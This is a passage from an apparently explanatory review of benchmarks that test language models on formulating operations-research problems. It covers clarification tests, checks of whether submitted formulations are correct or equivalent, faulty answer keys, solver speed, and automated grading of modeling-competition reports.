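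Some of these failures have causes other than bad formulation. The language models had to write in AMPL, a language that keeps the formal model and its data in separate files, and many programs failed because they used undefined names. In the forecasting tasks, a series of seven or more past values doesn't determine the next one, but the scoring compares every answer with a single optimum, so a language model loses marks for a reasonable forecast that leads to a different answer.

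### When the outcome is uncertain

In all of these examples, the decision-maker knows the numbers once the data are in order. In stochastic modeling, some quantities are random, which changes the formulation as well as the arithmetic.

Suppose the workshop must decide what to make before it knows the demand for A, which is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and that unsold units earn nothing. The average demand is still 3, so a modeler might keep the old formal model and make 3 of A and 1 of B. But half the time only one unit of A sells, and the plan earns 8 on average, not 11. The objective should be

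3 · E[min(a, D)] + 2b

where D is the demand for A and E means the average over its possible values. Every unit of A after the first sells only half the time, so it is worth 1.5 on average, less than a unit of B. The best plan is now 2 of each, which earns 8.5 on average.

To write this, the modeler had to decide which quantity is random, how likely each of its values is, whether the decision comes before or after the outcome, and whether average earnings are the right goal. A cautious owner might prefer a guaranteed minimum.

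Kumar and colleagues tested language models on such problems in a three-part study for the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. The first part used the graduate coursework from Columbia, with 37 problems on probability, 23 on stochastic processes and 11 on modeling. On the modeling problems, the average scores out of 100 were 93 for o3-mini, 91 for o1, 75 for GPT-4o, 73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for DeepSeek-R1 and 58 for Llama 3.3 70B.

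The second part used eight modeling problems from past doctoral qualifying exams at Columbia Business School. The exams are private, so the language models had probably not seen the problems. Human graders gave o3-mini an average of 96, o1 95 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85. The pass mark was 60. The models lost most of their marks for missing calculations or proof steps. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models were at least on par with doctoral candidates. But they note that exam problems are less open-ended than homework, so that graders can mark them fairly.

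In the third part, which is closer to practice, five language models received descriptions of six problems from SimOpt, a public library, and had to write programs that simulate the situation and search for a good decision. The exam results did not predict how well the models did on this task. GPT-4o failed to produce a reasonable answer to the newsvendor problem, a textbook case of ordering stock before demand is known. In a problem with a slow, cheap supplier and a fast, expensive one, both GPT-4o and o1 mishandled the timing of orders and backlogs and got absurd costs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the weakest of these three on the exam, did best here and came close to the optimum on five of the six problems.

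The most informative case for formulation is an iron mine that must decide when to produce and when to sell as the price fluctuates. The five language models built different simulations from the same description, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't compare the simulated profits. All of these language models are now old and the sample is small, so the results are better evidence of the difference between exam problems and working simulations than of what current systems can do.

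### When the client leaves something out

Clients rarely describe a problem completely. The OR-Clarify test measures whether a language model detects the missing information. Ge and colleagues took 100 complete problems, broke each into separate facts and hid about half of those concerning the objective, the rules or the assumptions, 178 in total. They left the numbers visible, along with anything a reader could work out from the rest. Another language model plays the client. It has the hidden facts but reveals one only when a question calls for it.

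A run succeeds if, before declaring itself ready, the language model uncovers every hidden fact that would materially change the formal model. Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 58 percent of runs. When the language models had to offer multiple-choice answers with their questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 51 percent, GPT-5.5 45 percent and GLM-5.1 43 percent. They typically asked only two or three questions.

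The main weakness is that language models stop asking questions too soon. Ge and colleagues built a method that keeps a running list of unresolved gaps and uses it to choose questions. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's multiple-choice score from 51 to 68 percent, but also raised the number of questions from about two to ten. With free-form questions, the gain was smaller, and the model still stopped too early in 41 percent of runs. ORPilot's interview method did better with free-form questions and scored 58 percent with about five questions.

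Every case in OR-Clarify has something missing, so the test can't show whether a language model would recognize a description that was complete from the start. It also gives credit only for questions about facts that the researchers hid, so a model gets none for a good question about something the original problem never specified, such as which power units were running before the plan began.

When a description leaves out numbers, *SAILOR* has a language model write the program, guessing where necessary, and marks every number that doesn't appear in the text. It then varies each guess, solves the problem again and asks first about numbers that are both uncertain and influential. If the workshop's description omitted the sales limit for B, asking about it could wait, because any guess of 1 or more would give the same optimum. The number of machine-hours is worth asking about, since an extra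 hour would add 2 to earnings.

The researchers tested this on 1,723 problems from seven sets, using GPT-5.3-Codex to write the programs. The final optimum matched the reference answer in 27 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the set, after an average of 1.4 to 5.7 questions. The clever ordering of questions brought no clear benefit. Using a weaker language model to write the programs lowered the match rate by 28 to 55 percentage points. Learning the missing number therefore helps little if the rest of the formal model is wrong. The simulated user always knew the exact value, which a real client often doesn't.

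*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) uses a test that is closer to working with a real client. It simplifies a San Francisco project to change school start times to ten schools with three possible times each, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, schedules. An earlier attempt in Boston to set start times by optimization had failed because the people affected felt excluded. In the test, language models play principals, parents and transport coordinators, each with a hidden rule for scoring schedules. They talk as such people might, saying for instance that early mornings are hard on families, and they react to the schedules that the system under test proposes.

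Over nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated stakeholders ended up with their best possible schedule 65 percent of the time. After a single exchange, they had it 17 percent of the time, even though they had tried to say everything relevant at the start. A one-shot test can therefore badly underestimate a system that would do well with feedback. It can also fail to reveal that a system never asks for feedback, because the standard test sets supply the whole description at once and end with the first answer. *OR-Space* (2026) departs from the one-shot format in another way, by having language models revise and explain formal models as well as build them.

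The San Francisco simulation still begins after much of the formulation is done. The researchers had already decided that the choice was among school start times, so no conversation could end with the district redrawing its bus routes and keeping its start times. Three of their four systems also received a base formulation, and one of those three could change it only through four predefined operations, such as forbidding a start time for a school or adjusting the weight on bus costs.

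## Deciding whether a submitted formulation is correct

Nearly all of these scores come from objective-value matching, which compares the optimum computed from the submitted formal model with a number in an answer key. A less strict check could test only whether the program runs. A stricter one could compare the variables and constraints one by one, or try to prove that the submission is equivalent to the reference formulation, the formal model that the test's designers treat as correct. Stricter checks aren't always more accurate, because they can reject correct formulations for more reasons.

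### Does the program run?

It is easy to check whether a program crashes, but a program that runs can still contain the wrong formulation, because a solver will solve whatever formal model it receives. In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 6,171 programs that 11 language models had written for optimization problems. The solver reported an optimal solution for 4,602 of them, and 338 of those had the wrong value.

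In *ModelEquivBench*, Zhu and Xu (2026) used exact arithmetic to prove how submissions differ from a reference. They gave three language models 173 problems, each described in two ways. Among the programs that produced a readable formal model, 49 of GPT-5.4's 334 provably differed from the reference in at least one respect, as did 35 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 156 and 25 of Qwen3.5's 196. All of these differing programs would have passed a test that checked only whether the program worked.

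The same study suggests how such a test can reject good work. Sonnet failed to produce a readable formal model in 190 of its 346 attempts, while GPT-5.4 failed in only 12. Zhu and Xu required a single self-contained program that exported a file in a particular format, and they allowed no second try. Sonnet 4.6 did well with *ORPilot*, so it probably understood many of the problems it failed here.

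### Does the optimum match?

Objective-value matching allows only for rounding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, for example, accept a computed optimum z if it is close enough to the reference value z*:

|z − z*| / (|z*| + 1) ≤ 0.000001

A wrong formal model can still pass, as in the earlier example from Mamo, but new data can expose the error. The workshop has 4 machine-hours and can sell at most 3 units of A, which earn 3 each, and 2 units of B, which earn 2 each. Suppose a language model leaves out the limit on B. The optimum is still 11, because the best plan includes only one unit of B. But if the limit on A falls from 3 to 1, the correct optimum is 7, from 1 unit of A and 2 of B. Without the limit on B, the optimum is 9, from 1 unit of A and 3 of B, which is more B than the workshop can sell.

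| Sales limit on A | Optimum of the correct formal model | Optimum without the limit on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

The error is visible in two of the five rows. A tester who picked one of these limits at random would miss it 60 percent of the time. With five independent picks, the tester would miss it only about 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵). Testing on several sets of data can therefore catch errors that checking a single number would miss.

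However, it requires a submission that accepts new data and a reference formulation that the tester can solve again, whereas most answer keys contain only a number. Mamo's key also lists the best values of the decision variables, but those wouldn't distinguish the two formal models here, since both give 3 of A and 1 of B.

The test data also have to include the cases where an error matters. *FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from EvoCut, a system in which a language model proposes extra constraints to speed up a solver. The task was to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, and one proposed constraint forbids any loop of three cities that includes the first city. With four or more cities this is harmless, because such a loop would leave a city out. With exactly three, every tour is such a loop, so the constraint forbids every valid solution. A tester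 could run thousands of larger cases without finding this error.

In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three experts read 128 formulations, half from a plain language model and half from the paper's own system, AutoREM. Only 3 of the 120 formulations with a matching optimum were false matches, meaning they were structurally wrong, but all 3 came from the plain language model. AutoREM led by 6 points under objective-value matching and by 11 points under the experts' judgments. Zhu and Xu found no false matches, although their method left many comparisons undecided.

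Objective-value matching also rejects some correct formulations. If a language model counts the workshop's earnings in cents, its optimum is 1,100 instead of 11, although the recommended plan is the same. *SOVER* (2026) avoids this by comparing the best solutions instead of their objective values. It treats two formulations as equivalent if some mapping turns the best solutions of one into the best solutions of the other.

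### Do the variables and constraints match?

Comparing the parts of the two formal models would reveal the workshop's missing limit on any data. The NL4Opt competition did this by converting both to a standard form and comparing the coefficients, which gives only a pass or a fail. In October 2025, Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, proposed a set of measures that give partial credit:

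- Constraint precision is the share of the submitted constraints that appear in the reference.
- Constraint recall is the share of the reference's constraints that appear in the submission.
- Precision and recall for decision variables work the same way.
- Constraint error compares each matched pair of constraints on 100 random sets of values and measures how far apart the results are, as a root mean squared error. A similar measure covers the objective.
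- The optimality gap is the relative difference between the submission's optimum and the reference's.

The workshop has five constraints, counting the two requirements that quantities can't be negative. A submission that leaves out the limit on B has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an optimality gap of 0.

Refai and Ahmed tested GPT-5 and two much smaller language models, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B, on four problems from ComplexOR using six prompts, which gave 72 formulations. GPT-5 did best overall. In the published tables, 53 formulations have an optimality gap of zero, but 12 of those lack at least one constraint in the reference formulation.

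Some of the omissions are serious. One problem is to schedule aircraft landings with enough time between each pair of planes. With four of the six prompts, GPT-5 enforced the separation rules only partially, yet its optimality gap was zero each time. With different arrival times, the same formal models could schedule two planes too close together.

Other differences hardly matter. DeepSeek lost recall on a diet problem for not stating that food quantities can't be negative, though the omission didn't change the optimum. Llama lost a third of its precision on a packing problem for stating that variables can't be negative when they could only be 0 or 1 anyway. A missing separation rule and a missing formality affect the scores in the same way, so someone still has to read the formulation to tell them apart.

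Refai and Ahmed conclude that constraint error is the most reliable predictor of the solver's result, because its correlation with the optimality gap is 0.92. This figure depends on a single run in which Llama's gap was 160; no other recorded gap exceeded 1. Without that run, the correlation in the published tables is about 0.2. Constraint error also changes with notation. For example, 2a + 2b ≤ 8 and a + b ≤ 4 are the same constraint, but substituting the same values of a and b into each gives different numbers.

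More sophisticated methods represent each formal model as a network of variables and constraints, so that their names and order don't matter. Zhu and Xu's own version of one such method, ORGEval, rejected 51 of the 233 submissions whose constraints provably allowed exactly the same solutions as the reference's. Some of the 51 may have deserved rejection because of their objectives, which this proof did not cover. In at least one case, though, the objective and the best solutions also provably matched.

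### Are the two formulations equivalent?

The language model might also have chosen different variables. Instead of a and b, it could use a and the total number of units made, t:

maximize 2t + a, subject to t ≤ 4, 0 ≤ a ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ t − a ≤ 2

This formal model of the workshop is correct, but it would score badly if a tester matched its variables and constraints one by one against those of a reference model.

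*EquivaMap* (2025) handles such cases with an idea from complexity theory, where researchers show that one problem can stand in for another by giving a procedure that converts the solutions. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads both formulations and proposes a linear formula for each of the reference's variables. Here a stays as it is, and b = t − a.
2. A solver finds an optimal solution to the submission, in this case t = 4 and a = 3.
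3. The formulas convert that solution into values for the reference's variables, a = 3 and b = 1.
4. The program checks that these values satisfy the reference's constraints and are optimal there. They are, so it accepts the submission.

The language model's judgment about equivalence does not affect the verdict. If the language model proposes a bad formula, the converted solution will usually fail the check, so its mistakes mostly lead to false rejections. The method also accepts the formulation in cents, because the converted plan is optimal in the reference.

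However, EquivaMap checks only one set of data. If the submission omits the limit on B, the solver returns 3 of A and 1 of B, which is also feasible and optimal in the reference. EquivaMap therefore accepts the faulty model, just as objective-value matching does. The tests in *EquivaMap* couldn't reveal this weakness, because when *EquivaMap* deleted a constraint to create a wrong formulation, that constraint was one that limited the optimum.

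Robbins and colleagues built a harder test with 54 pairs of formulations, 42 equivalent and 12 not. EquivaMap judged 81.5 percent of the pairs correctly, and comparing optima judged 83.3 percent correctly. EquivaMap was right about both pairs with a rescaled objective and about two different problems that happened to have the same optimum, all of which comparing optima got wrong. But EquivaMap rejected all five equivalent pairs whose solutions no linear formula could convert. For example, one formulation of a tour might list only the trips between cities, while another also gives each city's position in the sequence. Working out the positions means following the tour from the start, which a linear formula generally can't do. Both methods accepted every invalid extra constraint in the test. Robbins and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so ordinary submissions would probably produce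 fewer errors.

FLARE tries to prove that two formulations are equivalent for all possible data. A language model translates both into Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. It then has to find mappings in both directions that turn every allowed solution of one formulation into an allowed solution of the other, and show that better solutions stay better. With Claude Opus 5, FLARE judged all 54 pairs correctly, at an average of seven minutes and $1.18 per pair. In a simpler version, Opus 5 received the same definition of equivalence and gave a verdict without a proof. It also judged every pair correctly in each of three runs, at 14 seconds and 5 cents per pair.

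When FLARE finds no proof, the formulations might still be equivalent. FLARE's definition of equivalence also excludes some legitimate shortcuts, such as a constraint that removes only solutions that aren't optimal. Zhu and Xu's method can be inconclusive too. It checks several relations separately, such as whether two formal models allow the same solutions and whether they rank them in the same order, and returns "unknown" when it can't prove or disprove one. It matched the variables in 277 of GPT-5.4's submissions to the reference's variables, but could decide whether the allowed solutions were the same for only 114 of those submissions.

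Equivalence depends on assumptions, which is the bigger difficulty for messy problems. Robbins and colleagues wrote out every assumption that the original descriptions left implicit. When they removed these assumptions from the simpler version's prompt and let the language model supply its own, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 96 to 76 percent. The description of the workshop with four and a half machine-hours, for example, can be read as allowing half units or only whole ones, so even a perfect checker would reject a submission based on one reading if the reference used the other.

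### When the answer key is wrong

All of these methods except the first assume that the reference is correct. It is often wrong, as the errors in IndustryOR showed. In the survey by Xiao and colleagues, 11 experts checked seven test sets, and at least three experts confirmed each error. Zhang and colleagues audited three sets, two of which were also in the survey.

| Test set | Faulty, according to Xiao and colleagues | Needing correction or clarification, according to Zhang and colleagues |
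|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR | at least 54.0% | 50% |
| NL4Opt | at least 26.4% | |
| ComplexOR | at least 24.3% | |
| Mamo, complex problems | at least 23.7% | 51% |
| NLP4LP | at least 21.7% | |
| OptiBench (605 problems) | at least 16.0% | |
| Mamo, easy problems | at least 8.1% | |
| OptMATH | | 41% |

Besides wrong numbers in the key, the faults include descriptions that leave out data or contradict themselves, so that no solution exists. Other descriptions allow unlimited profit because a limit is missing. Some don't specify whether quantities must be whole numbers, and some round inconsistently. The audits also used different standards, since a problem can need clarification without being wrong. This difference may explain why they disagree about Mamo's complex problems.

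These error rates make small differences between systems almost meaningless. Suppose one system formulates 80 percent of problems correctly and another 75 percent, and half the answer keys are wrong. If neither system ever reproduces a wrong answer from the key, they score 40 and 37.5 percent, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. If the two systems' results are treated as independent, a tester would need about 550 problems with correct keys for the gap to be twice its standard error, or about 3,000 with half the keys wrong, while IndustryOR has only 100 problems.

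The weaker system could even score higher. If it reproduces the answer key's mistake on 10 of every 50 faulty problems, its score rises to 47.5 percent. A language model could reproduce such mistakes if it trained on data from the same source as the test. Zhang and colleagues had a stronger language model re-solve the 2,700 training problems that accompany IndustryOR, using hints from experts and a majority vote over 64 attempts. Its final answer differed from the original on 602 of them, or 22 percent. Some of these differences may not be errors in the original, but a language model trained on the old answers would have learned some mistakes.

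A team of operations-research faculty and doctoral students reviewed the three test sets four times over a month to correct them. The language model GPT-OSS-20B, tested the same way on both versions, scored between 40 and 60 percent on the original sets and between 70 and 90 percent on the corrected ones. The original scores had greatly understated its ability at formulation.

Fairer marking explains only part of the rise. The team also clarified ambiguous descriptions, which makes the problems easier to formulate. A cleaned test set better measures whether a language model can translate complete descriptions, but it gives the model fewer chances to show that it can notice what is missing.

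Cleaning also involves judgments that another expert might dispute. In one Mamo problem, some regions have surplus medicines and others have shortages, and the description gives the transport cost between each pair of regions. The base language model considered only direct shipments from regions with a surplus to regions with a shortage. Zhang and colleagues count this as an error, because sending medicines through a third region is sometimes cheaper. Their hints for such problems allow intermediate stops unless the description rules them out. This convention is reasonable, but a health service that can't reload medicines along the way would prefer a model with only direct shipments.

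### Correct but slow

Two equivalent formulations can take very different amounts of time to solve. Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 6, but must be at most 2 when a yes-or-no variable z equals 1. Either of these constraints will do:

x ≤ 2 + 8(1 − z) or x ≤ 2 + 4(1 − z)

If z is 1, both constraints limit x to 2, and if z is 0, neither adds anything to the existing limit of 6. But solvers usually begin by letting z take fractional values, to get a quick estimate of how good a solution could be. At z = ½, the first constraint still lets x reach 6, while the second limits it to 4. The second therefore gives a more realistic estimate, which can save the solver a lot of searching.

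Li and colleagues studied such choices in September 2026 with a benchmark called EfficientOpt. They collected 50 techniques that experts use to make formal models faster, and adapted problems from Mamo and OptMATH so that a particular technique would apply. Each of the 561 resulting tasks has an ordinary reference formulation and an expert one that uses the technique. The 11 language models were given neither formulation, nor told which technique to look for.

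Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right optimum for 91 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 for 80 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 for 79 percent. On the tasks they solved correctly, the language models' programs needed 1.49 to 2.03 times as much total solver time as the expert versions, but only 0.46 to 0.66 times as much as the conventional ones. The comparison with the expert versions is somewhat unfair to the language models, because each task was designed around the technique that the expert version uses.

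For most tasks, the difference in solving time would hardly matter to a client. The typical correct program solved in 23 to 36 seconds, depending on the language model. But the slowest tenth of the programs took about 70 percent of the total solving time. In one case, GPT-5.5's formal model took 236 times as long to solve as the expert's. Counting variables and constraints wouldn't have identified the slow programs reliably. Of the 735 correct programs with smaller formal models than the expert's, 449 were still slower.

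Li and colleagues score correctness and time separately, so a slow formulation can still count as correct. This makes sense because speed depends on the computer, the solver and the amount of data, none of which affects whether a formal model represents the workshop correctly. Solver time is also only part of the total time. In 17 percent of the correct runs, preparing the data and building the formal model took longer than solving it.

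A hospital that needs tomorrow's timetable tonight can't use a formal model that takes a week to solve. In that case the deadline is a requirement of the task, so the task description should state it and the test should enforce it. Without a deadline, speed is better scored separately from correctness.

Rewarding speed can also conflict with the stricter tests of correctness. In the case where GPT-5.5 was 236 times slower, several production blocks share a pool of labor. GPT-5.5 used a variable for how intensively each block uses each production method, as most modelers would. The expert version uses a price for labor and one further variable per block. It has the same optimum, but almost none of its variables or constraints correspond to those in the conventional version, so a tester who matched them one by one would mark the expert version wrong. The expert version also doesn't directly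 give how much each block should produce, so someone who wants a production plan as well as its value would need a further step to recover it.

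## Modeling competitions as a test

Modeling competitions let contestants decide what kind of model a problem calls for, whereas in most operations-research tests someone has already decided that it calls for an optimization program. COMAP runs two such competitions together, the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) and the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM). According to COMAP's *2026 MCM/ICM Results Are In* (2026), 32,213 teams took part in 2026.

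### What a team has to do

Under COMAP's *MCM/ICM Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions*, a team of up to three students has four days to choose one of six problems and write a report of at most 25 pages. They may use any data, books or software, including language models if they disclose their use, but they may not ask other people for help. The 2026 topics, listed in COMAP's *2026 MCM/ICM Problems*, include smartphone battery drain, a Moon colony served by a space elevator, and shading buildings from the sun.

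The report should state and justify the team's assumptions, explain why the formal model suits the problem, discuss how to test the model, and admit its weaknesses. COMAP sets no passing score. Its judges mainly consider how the team thought about the problem, though they also give considerable weight to the one-page summary. They don't look at the team's programs.

Many different answers can win a modeling competition. A 2025 problem concerned sustainable tourism in Juneau, Alaska. A team could write an optimization program that sets a daily limit on visitors and a fee, or a system of equations that follows visitor numbers, income and residents' goodwill over several years. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a winning report that recommended a limit of 11,000 visitors a day and a fee of $55. Three AI systems working on the same problem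 recommended limits between 14,000 and 20,000 and fees of $20 or $30. The best recommendation depends on how much weight the city gives to income, crowding and the environment, and the team has to choose those weights and defend them.

China's national undergraduate contest, CUMCM, is similar, but its problems lean toward engineering and optimization and more often have a definite numerical answer.

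An automated version of such a contest needs a replacement for the judges. One obvious option is to grade the whole report, but that could reward fluent prose despite a poor formal model. Another is to compare the final numbers with a winning team's, but that could penalize a legitimate alternative.

### Grading the whole report

Qian and colleagues chose to grade reports. Their benchmark, ModelingBench, has 68 COMAP problems from 2000 to 2025, ranging from middle school to university level. They left out problems that depended on physical measurements, unobtainable data or unclear pictures. The tested systems can search the web and run code, as students can.

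An LLM judge, GPT-4o, grades each report in several roles: an expert in modeling, an expert in data analysis, and two specialists suited to the problem, such as an environmental scientist for a question about forests and carbon. It scores six equally weighted qualities. The table compares award-winning student reports with those of the best AI system, DeepSeek-Chat working through ModelingAgent. ModelingAgent is a procedure that divides the work among several roles and has a critic send drafts back for revision.

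| Quality | Best AI system | Award-winning students |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the report | 88.8 | 96.3 |
| Completeness | 88.0 | 98.8 |
| Soundness of the modeling | 92.1 | 80.3 |
| Soundness of the data | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| Soundness of the analysis | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| Innovation | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| Average | 82.4 | 84.6 |

The students' small overall lead comes from their scores on structure and completeness. On the other four qualities, the AI system averages 79.5 and the students 78.2. On modeling, the quality closest to formulation, the AI system leads by 12 points. Either a language model from around the end of 2024 already modeled better than prize-winning students, or GPT-4o overrated that model's work.

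Qian and colleagues also asked people to rank samples of the modeling text, and the results give some reason to doubt GPT-4o's scores. The published percentages are consistent with 24 rankings for each comparison. GPT-4o had put DeepSeek-Chat first among seven language models, but people ranked it first only once in 24. They ranked QwQ-32B, GPT-4o's second choice, first 12 times. People and GPT-4o agreed more about weak work. People never ranked Llama 3.1 or Gemini 2.0 Thinking first, and GPT-4o had given these models two of its lowest scores. In the comparison of methods, people preferred ModelingAgent's text 11 times and the students' 10 times, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

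*MM-Agent* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-Bench, a set of 111 MCM and ICM problems. GPT-4o and people who had won at least an Honorable Mention in a modeling contest graded reports on 32 of the problems. They scored each report from 1 to 10 on its problem analysis, modeling rigor, practicality, and discussion of results and bias. On the problems from 2021 to 2024, an agent built on DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8.85, compared with 7.91 for the student reports.

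That comparison somewhat favors the agent, because the student reports only had to have earned an Honorable Mention, the second-lowest of COMAP's five levels for successful reports, or better. The practicality score, which makes up a quarter of the total, also hardly distinguishes one report from another. Every system in the comparison scored between 8.4 and 9.1 for practicality. When GPT-4o wrote reports without an agent procedure, it scored only 3.86 for rigor but 8.48 for practicality, close to the students' 8.79.

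Real contest judges provide some further evidence. Two undergraduate teams that used the agent as an assistant became Finalists in 2025, placing them in the top 2 percent of 27,456 teams. But the students also worked on the problem, so the award doesn't show whether they or the agent formulated it. Other researchers still use the four-part rubric, as in *Sci-Mind* (2026), which tests a system of debating agents.

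### Writing criteria for each problem

A rubric that has to fit every problem can't include the requirements specific to any one of them. Liu, Huang and colleagues, who divided modeling into the seven stages described in the first section, therefore wrote separate criteria for each problem. They used 97 problems from China's postgraduate modeling contest, in which only about 1 to 1.5 percent of participants win gold medals.

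They built the criteria in three steps:

1. A language model divides the problem into subtasks, and experts correct the division.
2. For each subtask and each of the seven stages, a language model writes specific criteria, with points and a description of what earns a high, middling or low score.
3. Experts check and revise the criteria, which then apply to every report on that problem.

One problem is to track maneuvering targets by radar. Its first subtask is to convert the distances, angles and times measured by several sensors into positions on a common map. One criterion for formulation is whether the report deals with the difference between the problem's angle convention and that of standard mathematical functions. A criterion for assumptions is whether the report says how far apart in time two sensors' readings may be. A grader giving a general score for "rigor" could easily overlook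 both.

The LLM judge has instructions to count only what the report explicitly contains and to cite the passage it relies on. This makes it harder for a report to earn marks just by naming an impressive method, but a sound assumption also counts as missing if the report doesn't state it.

### Do the automatic grades agree with people's?

Three graduate students who had won medals in modeling contests served as the experts. Liu, Huang and colleagues compared their grades with the automatic ones using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between reports, as opposed to differences between graders or noise. For n reports and k graders, the version they used is

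ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(C − E))

Here R measures how much the reports' average scores differ, C how much the graders' averages differ, and E the variation that remains. (All three are mean squares from an analysis of variance.)

Suppose an expert gives three reports 4, 6 and 8 points. The coefficient then depends on the second grader as follows.

| Second grader's scores | ICC |
|---|---|
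| 4, 6, 8 | 1 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 0.67 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 0 |

The grader in the middle row puts the reports in the right order and spaces them correctly, but adds two points to each. An ordinary correlation would be perfect, but this version of the ICC is lower because it requires the scores themselves to match. The grader in the last row can't tell the reports apart.

Scores based on the problem-specific criteria had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.673 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.012 for MM-Bench's generic rubric. Most of the generic rubric's scores lay between about 6.5 and 8.5, so it did little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

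The comparison puts the generic rubric at a disadvantage, because the experts graded with the same problem-specific criteria as the automatic judge, and the generic rubric didn't contain those criteria. The 0.673 shows that a language model can apply detailed criteria roughly as trained people do, but not that the contest's own judges would choose those criteria or rank the reports in the same order.

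Three reports that Liu, Huang and colleagues examined closely are more persuasive evidence against the generic rubric. One, on the radar problem, scored between 8.5 and 9 on all four of the rubric's qualities. It described a sophisticated chain of tracking methods, but the code didn't run, so none of the methods had been tested on the data.

The second report, on predicting the properties of molecules, scored 9.5 on three qualities and 8.5 on rigor. The problem called for particular procedures, such as fixed thresholds for discarding variables, and the report replaced them with more elaborate ones. Under the problem-specific grading, it scored as low as 0.5 out of 10 for constructing the formal model. Liu, Huang and colleagues accept that the replacements were reasonable in themselves, but the report never showed that they were equivalent or discussed how they affected the goal. The low score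 is fair if the client needed those procedures. But criteria written for one problem can bring back the difficulty with answer keys, since good alternatives would also lose marks if the criteria were written around one method where the problem allowed several.

A report on brain swelling after a hemorrhage received a perfect 10 under the generic rubric for its discussion of results and bias. Its formulation also scored mostly above 8 for the early stages under the detailed criteria. It lost marks mainly because it lacked runnable code and some required tables. A test of formulation alone would have to exclude the marks for code and tables.

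### Where the language models lost marks

The study tested Qwen language models with between 7 billion and 235 billion parameters, two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, and o4-mini. All scored highest for identifying and formulating the problem. They scored around 4 to 6 out of 10 for developing assumptions, constructing the formal model and solving it, and typically 2 to 3 for code and analysis of results. Liu, Huang and colleagues call performance in the early stages near-expert, but they give no scores by stage for human reports.

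The high scores for the early stages are partly a result of the procedure. Every language model followed the same steps, adapted from *MM-Agent*, and received the subtasks that the experts had approved. On the radar problem, for example, a model didn't have to work out that it should unify the coordinates, align the times and flag faulty readings before estimating any paths, because the subtasks already separated these jobs and put them in order. A model could therefore do well at "problem identification" by restating its instructions accurately. The scores don't measure how well it would have divided up the problem by itself.

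Some of the low scores for code also reflect whether the agent procedure put usable code in the report. Among the low-scoring cases at that stage, the report contained no usable code in 58 to 61 percent for three of the language models and in 89 percent for o4-mini. A student team in the MCM wouldn't lose marks for leaving out its programs.

The results on assumptions are more informative about formulation. The most common complaint about the low-scoring cases, made in roughly 70 percent of them, was that the report left a testable assumption untested. In more than half, the report didn't state the conditions under which the assumption holds. Plainly unrealistic assumptions were rare. When constructing the formal model, language models more often left out an essential part, such as a variable or constraint, than chose a structure that didn't fit the goal.

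Increasing the size of Qwen models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters improved performance on the early stages, though the gains shrank as the models grew, and did little for the later stages. The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones in the next benchmark are considerably stronger.

### Grading the numbers

Wu and colleagues use no LLM judges. Their benchmark, TB-MathModel, consists of 18 problems, which are problems A, B and C from both CUMCM and the MCM for each year from 2023 to 2025. An AI system receives the original statement, data and figures. It has four hours in a computing environment without internet access, and must return one structured file of answers, following a template that gives the name and type of each entry. The score depends only on the two to six numbers that answer each problem's final question.

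When higher or lower values of a quantity are better, as with revenue, an answer that matches or improves on the reference gets full marks. Scoring by distance from the reference would have penalized a system for improving on it. For other quantities, such as a physical speed, the closest answer scores highest.

To avoid treating one team's choices as the truth, Wu and colleagues collected 99 papers that had won the contests' top award and found usable numbers in 94 of them. Each problem has between 1 and 18 papers, with a median of 4. If a problem has P usable papers, and r₁ to r_P measure how close the submission comes to each paper on the quantities that paper reports, the score is

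(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_P) / P

A program also checks whether the answers are feasible. It rejects impossible values, such as a probability above 1, and answers that break a stated constraint, such as a field of solar mirrors rated below the required 60 megawatts. A single infeasible answer reduces the score for the whole problem to zero, which happened seven times, four of them on the solar field. Wu and colleagues also turned the checks into 624 statements for Lean to verify, to guard against mistakes in the checking program. But checking a file can't establish that the mirrors would produce 60 megawatts, which takes an independent simulation of the field.

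The table shows the results, averaged over three runs. The spread is the standard deviation between runs.

| AI system | Score (%) | Spread | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.58 | 2.93 | $246 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.11 | 1.33 | $273 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 59.81 | 1.25 | $2.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.75 | 1.55 | $99 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.23 | 1.12 | $23 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.78 | 1.30 | $28 |
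| Qwen3.8 Flash | 52.66 | 1.17 | $8 |

The top two scores differ by less than the variation between runs, and Wu and colleagues don't claim a significant difference between adjacent entries in the table. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores within five points of the leader at about a hundredth of the cost. Its score ranged only from 59.81 to 59.88 across four different agent programs.

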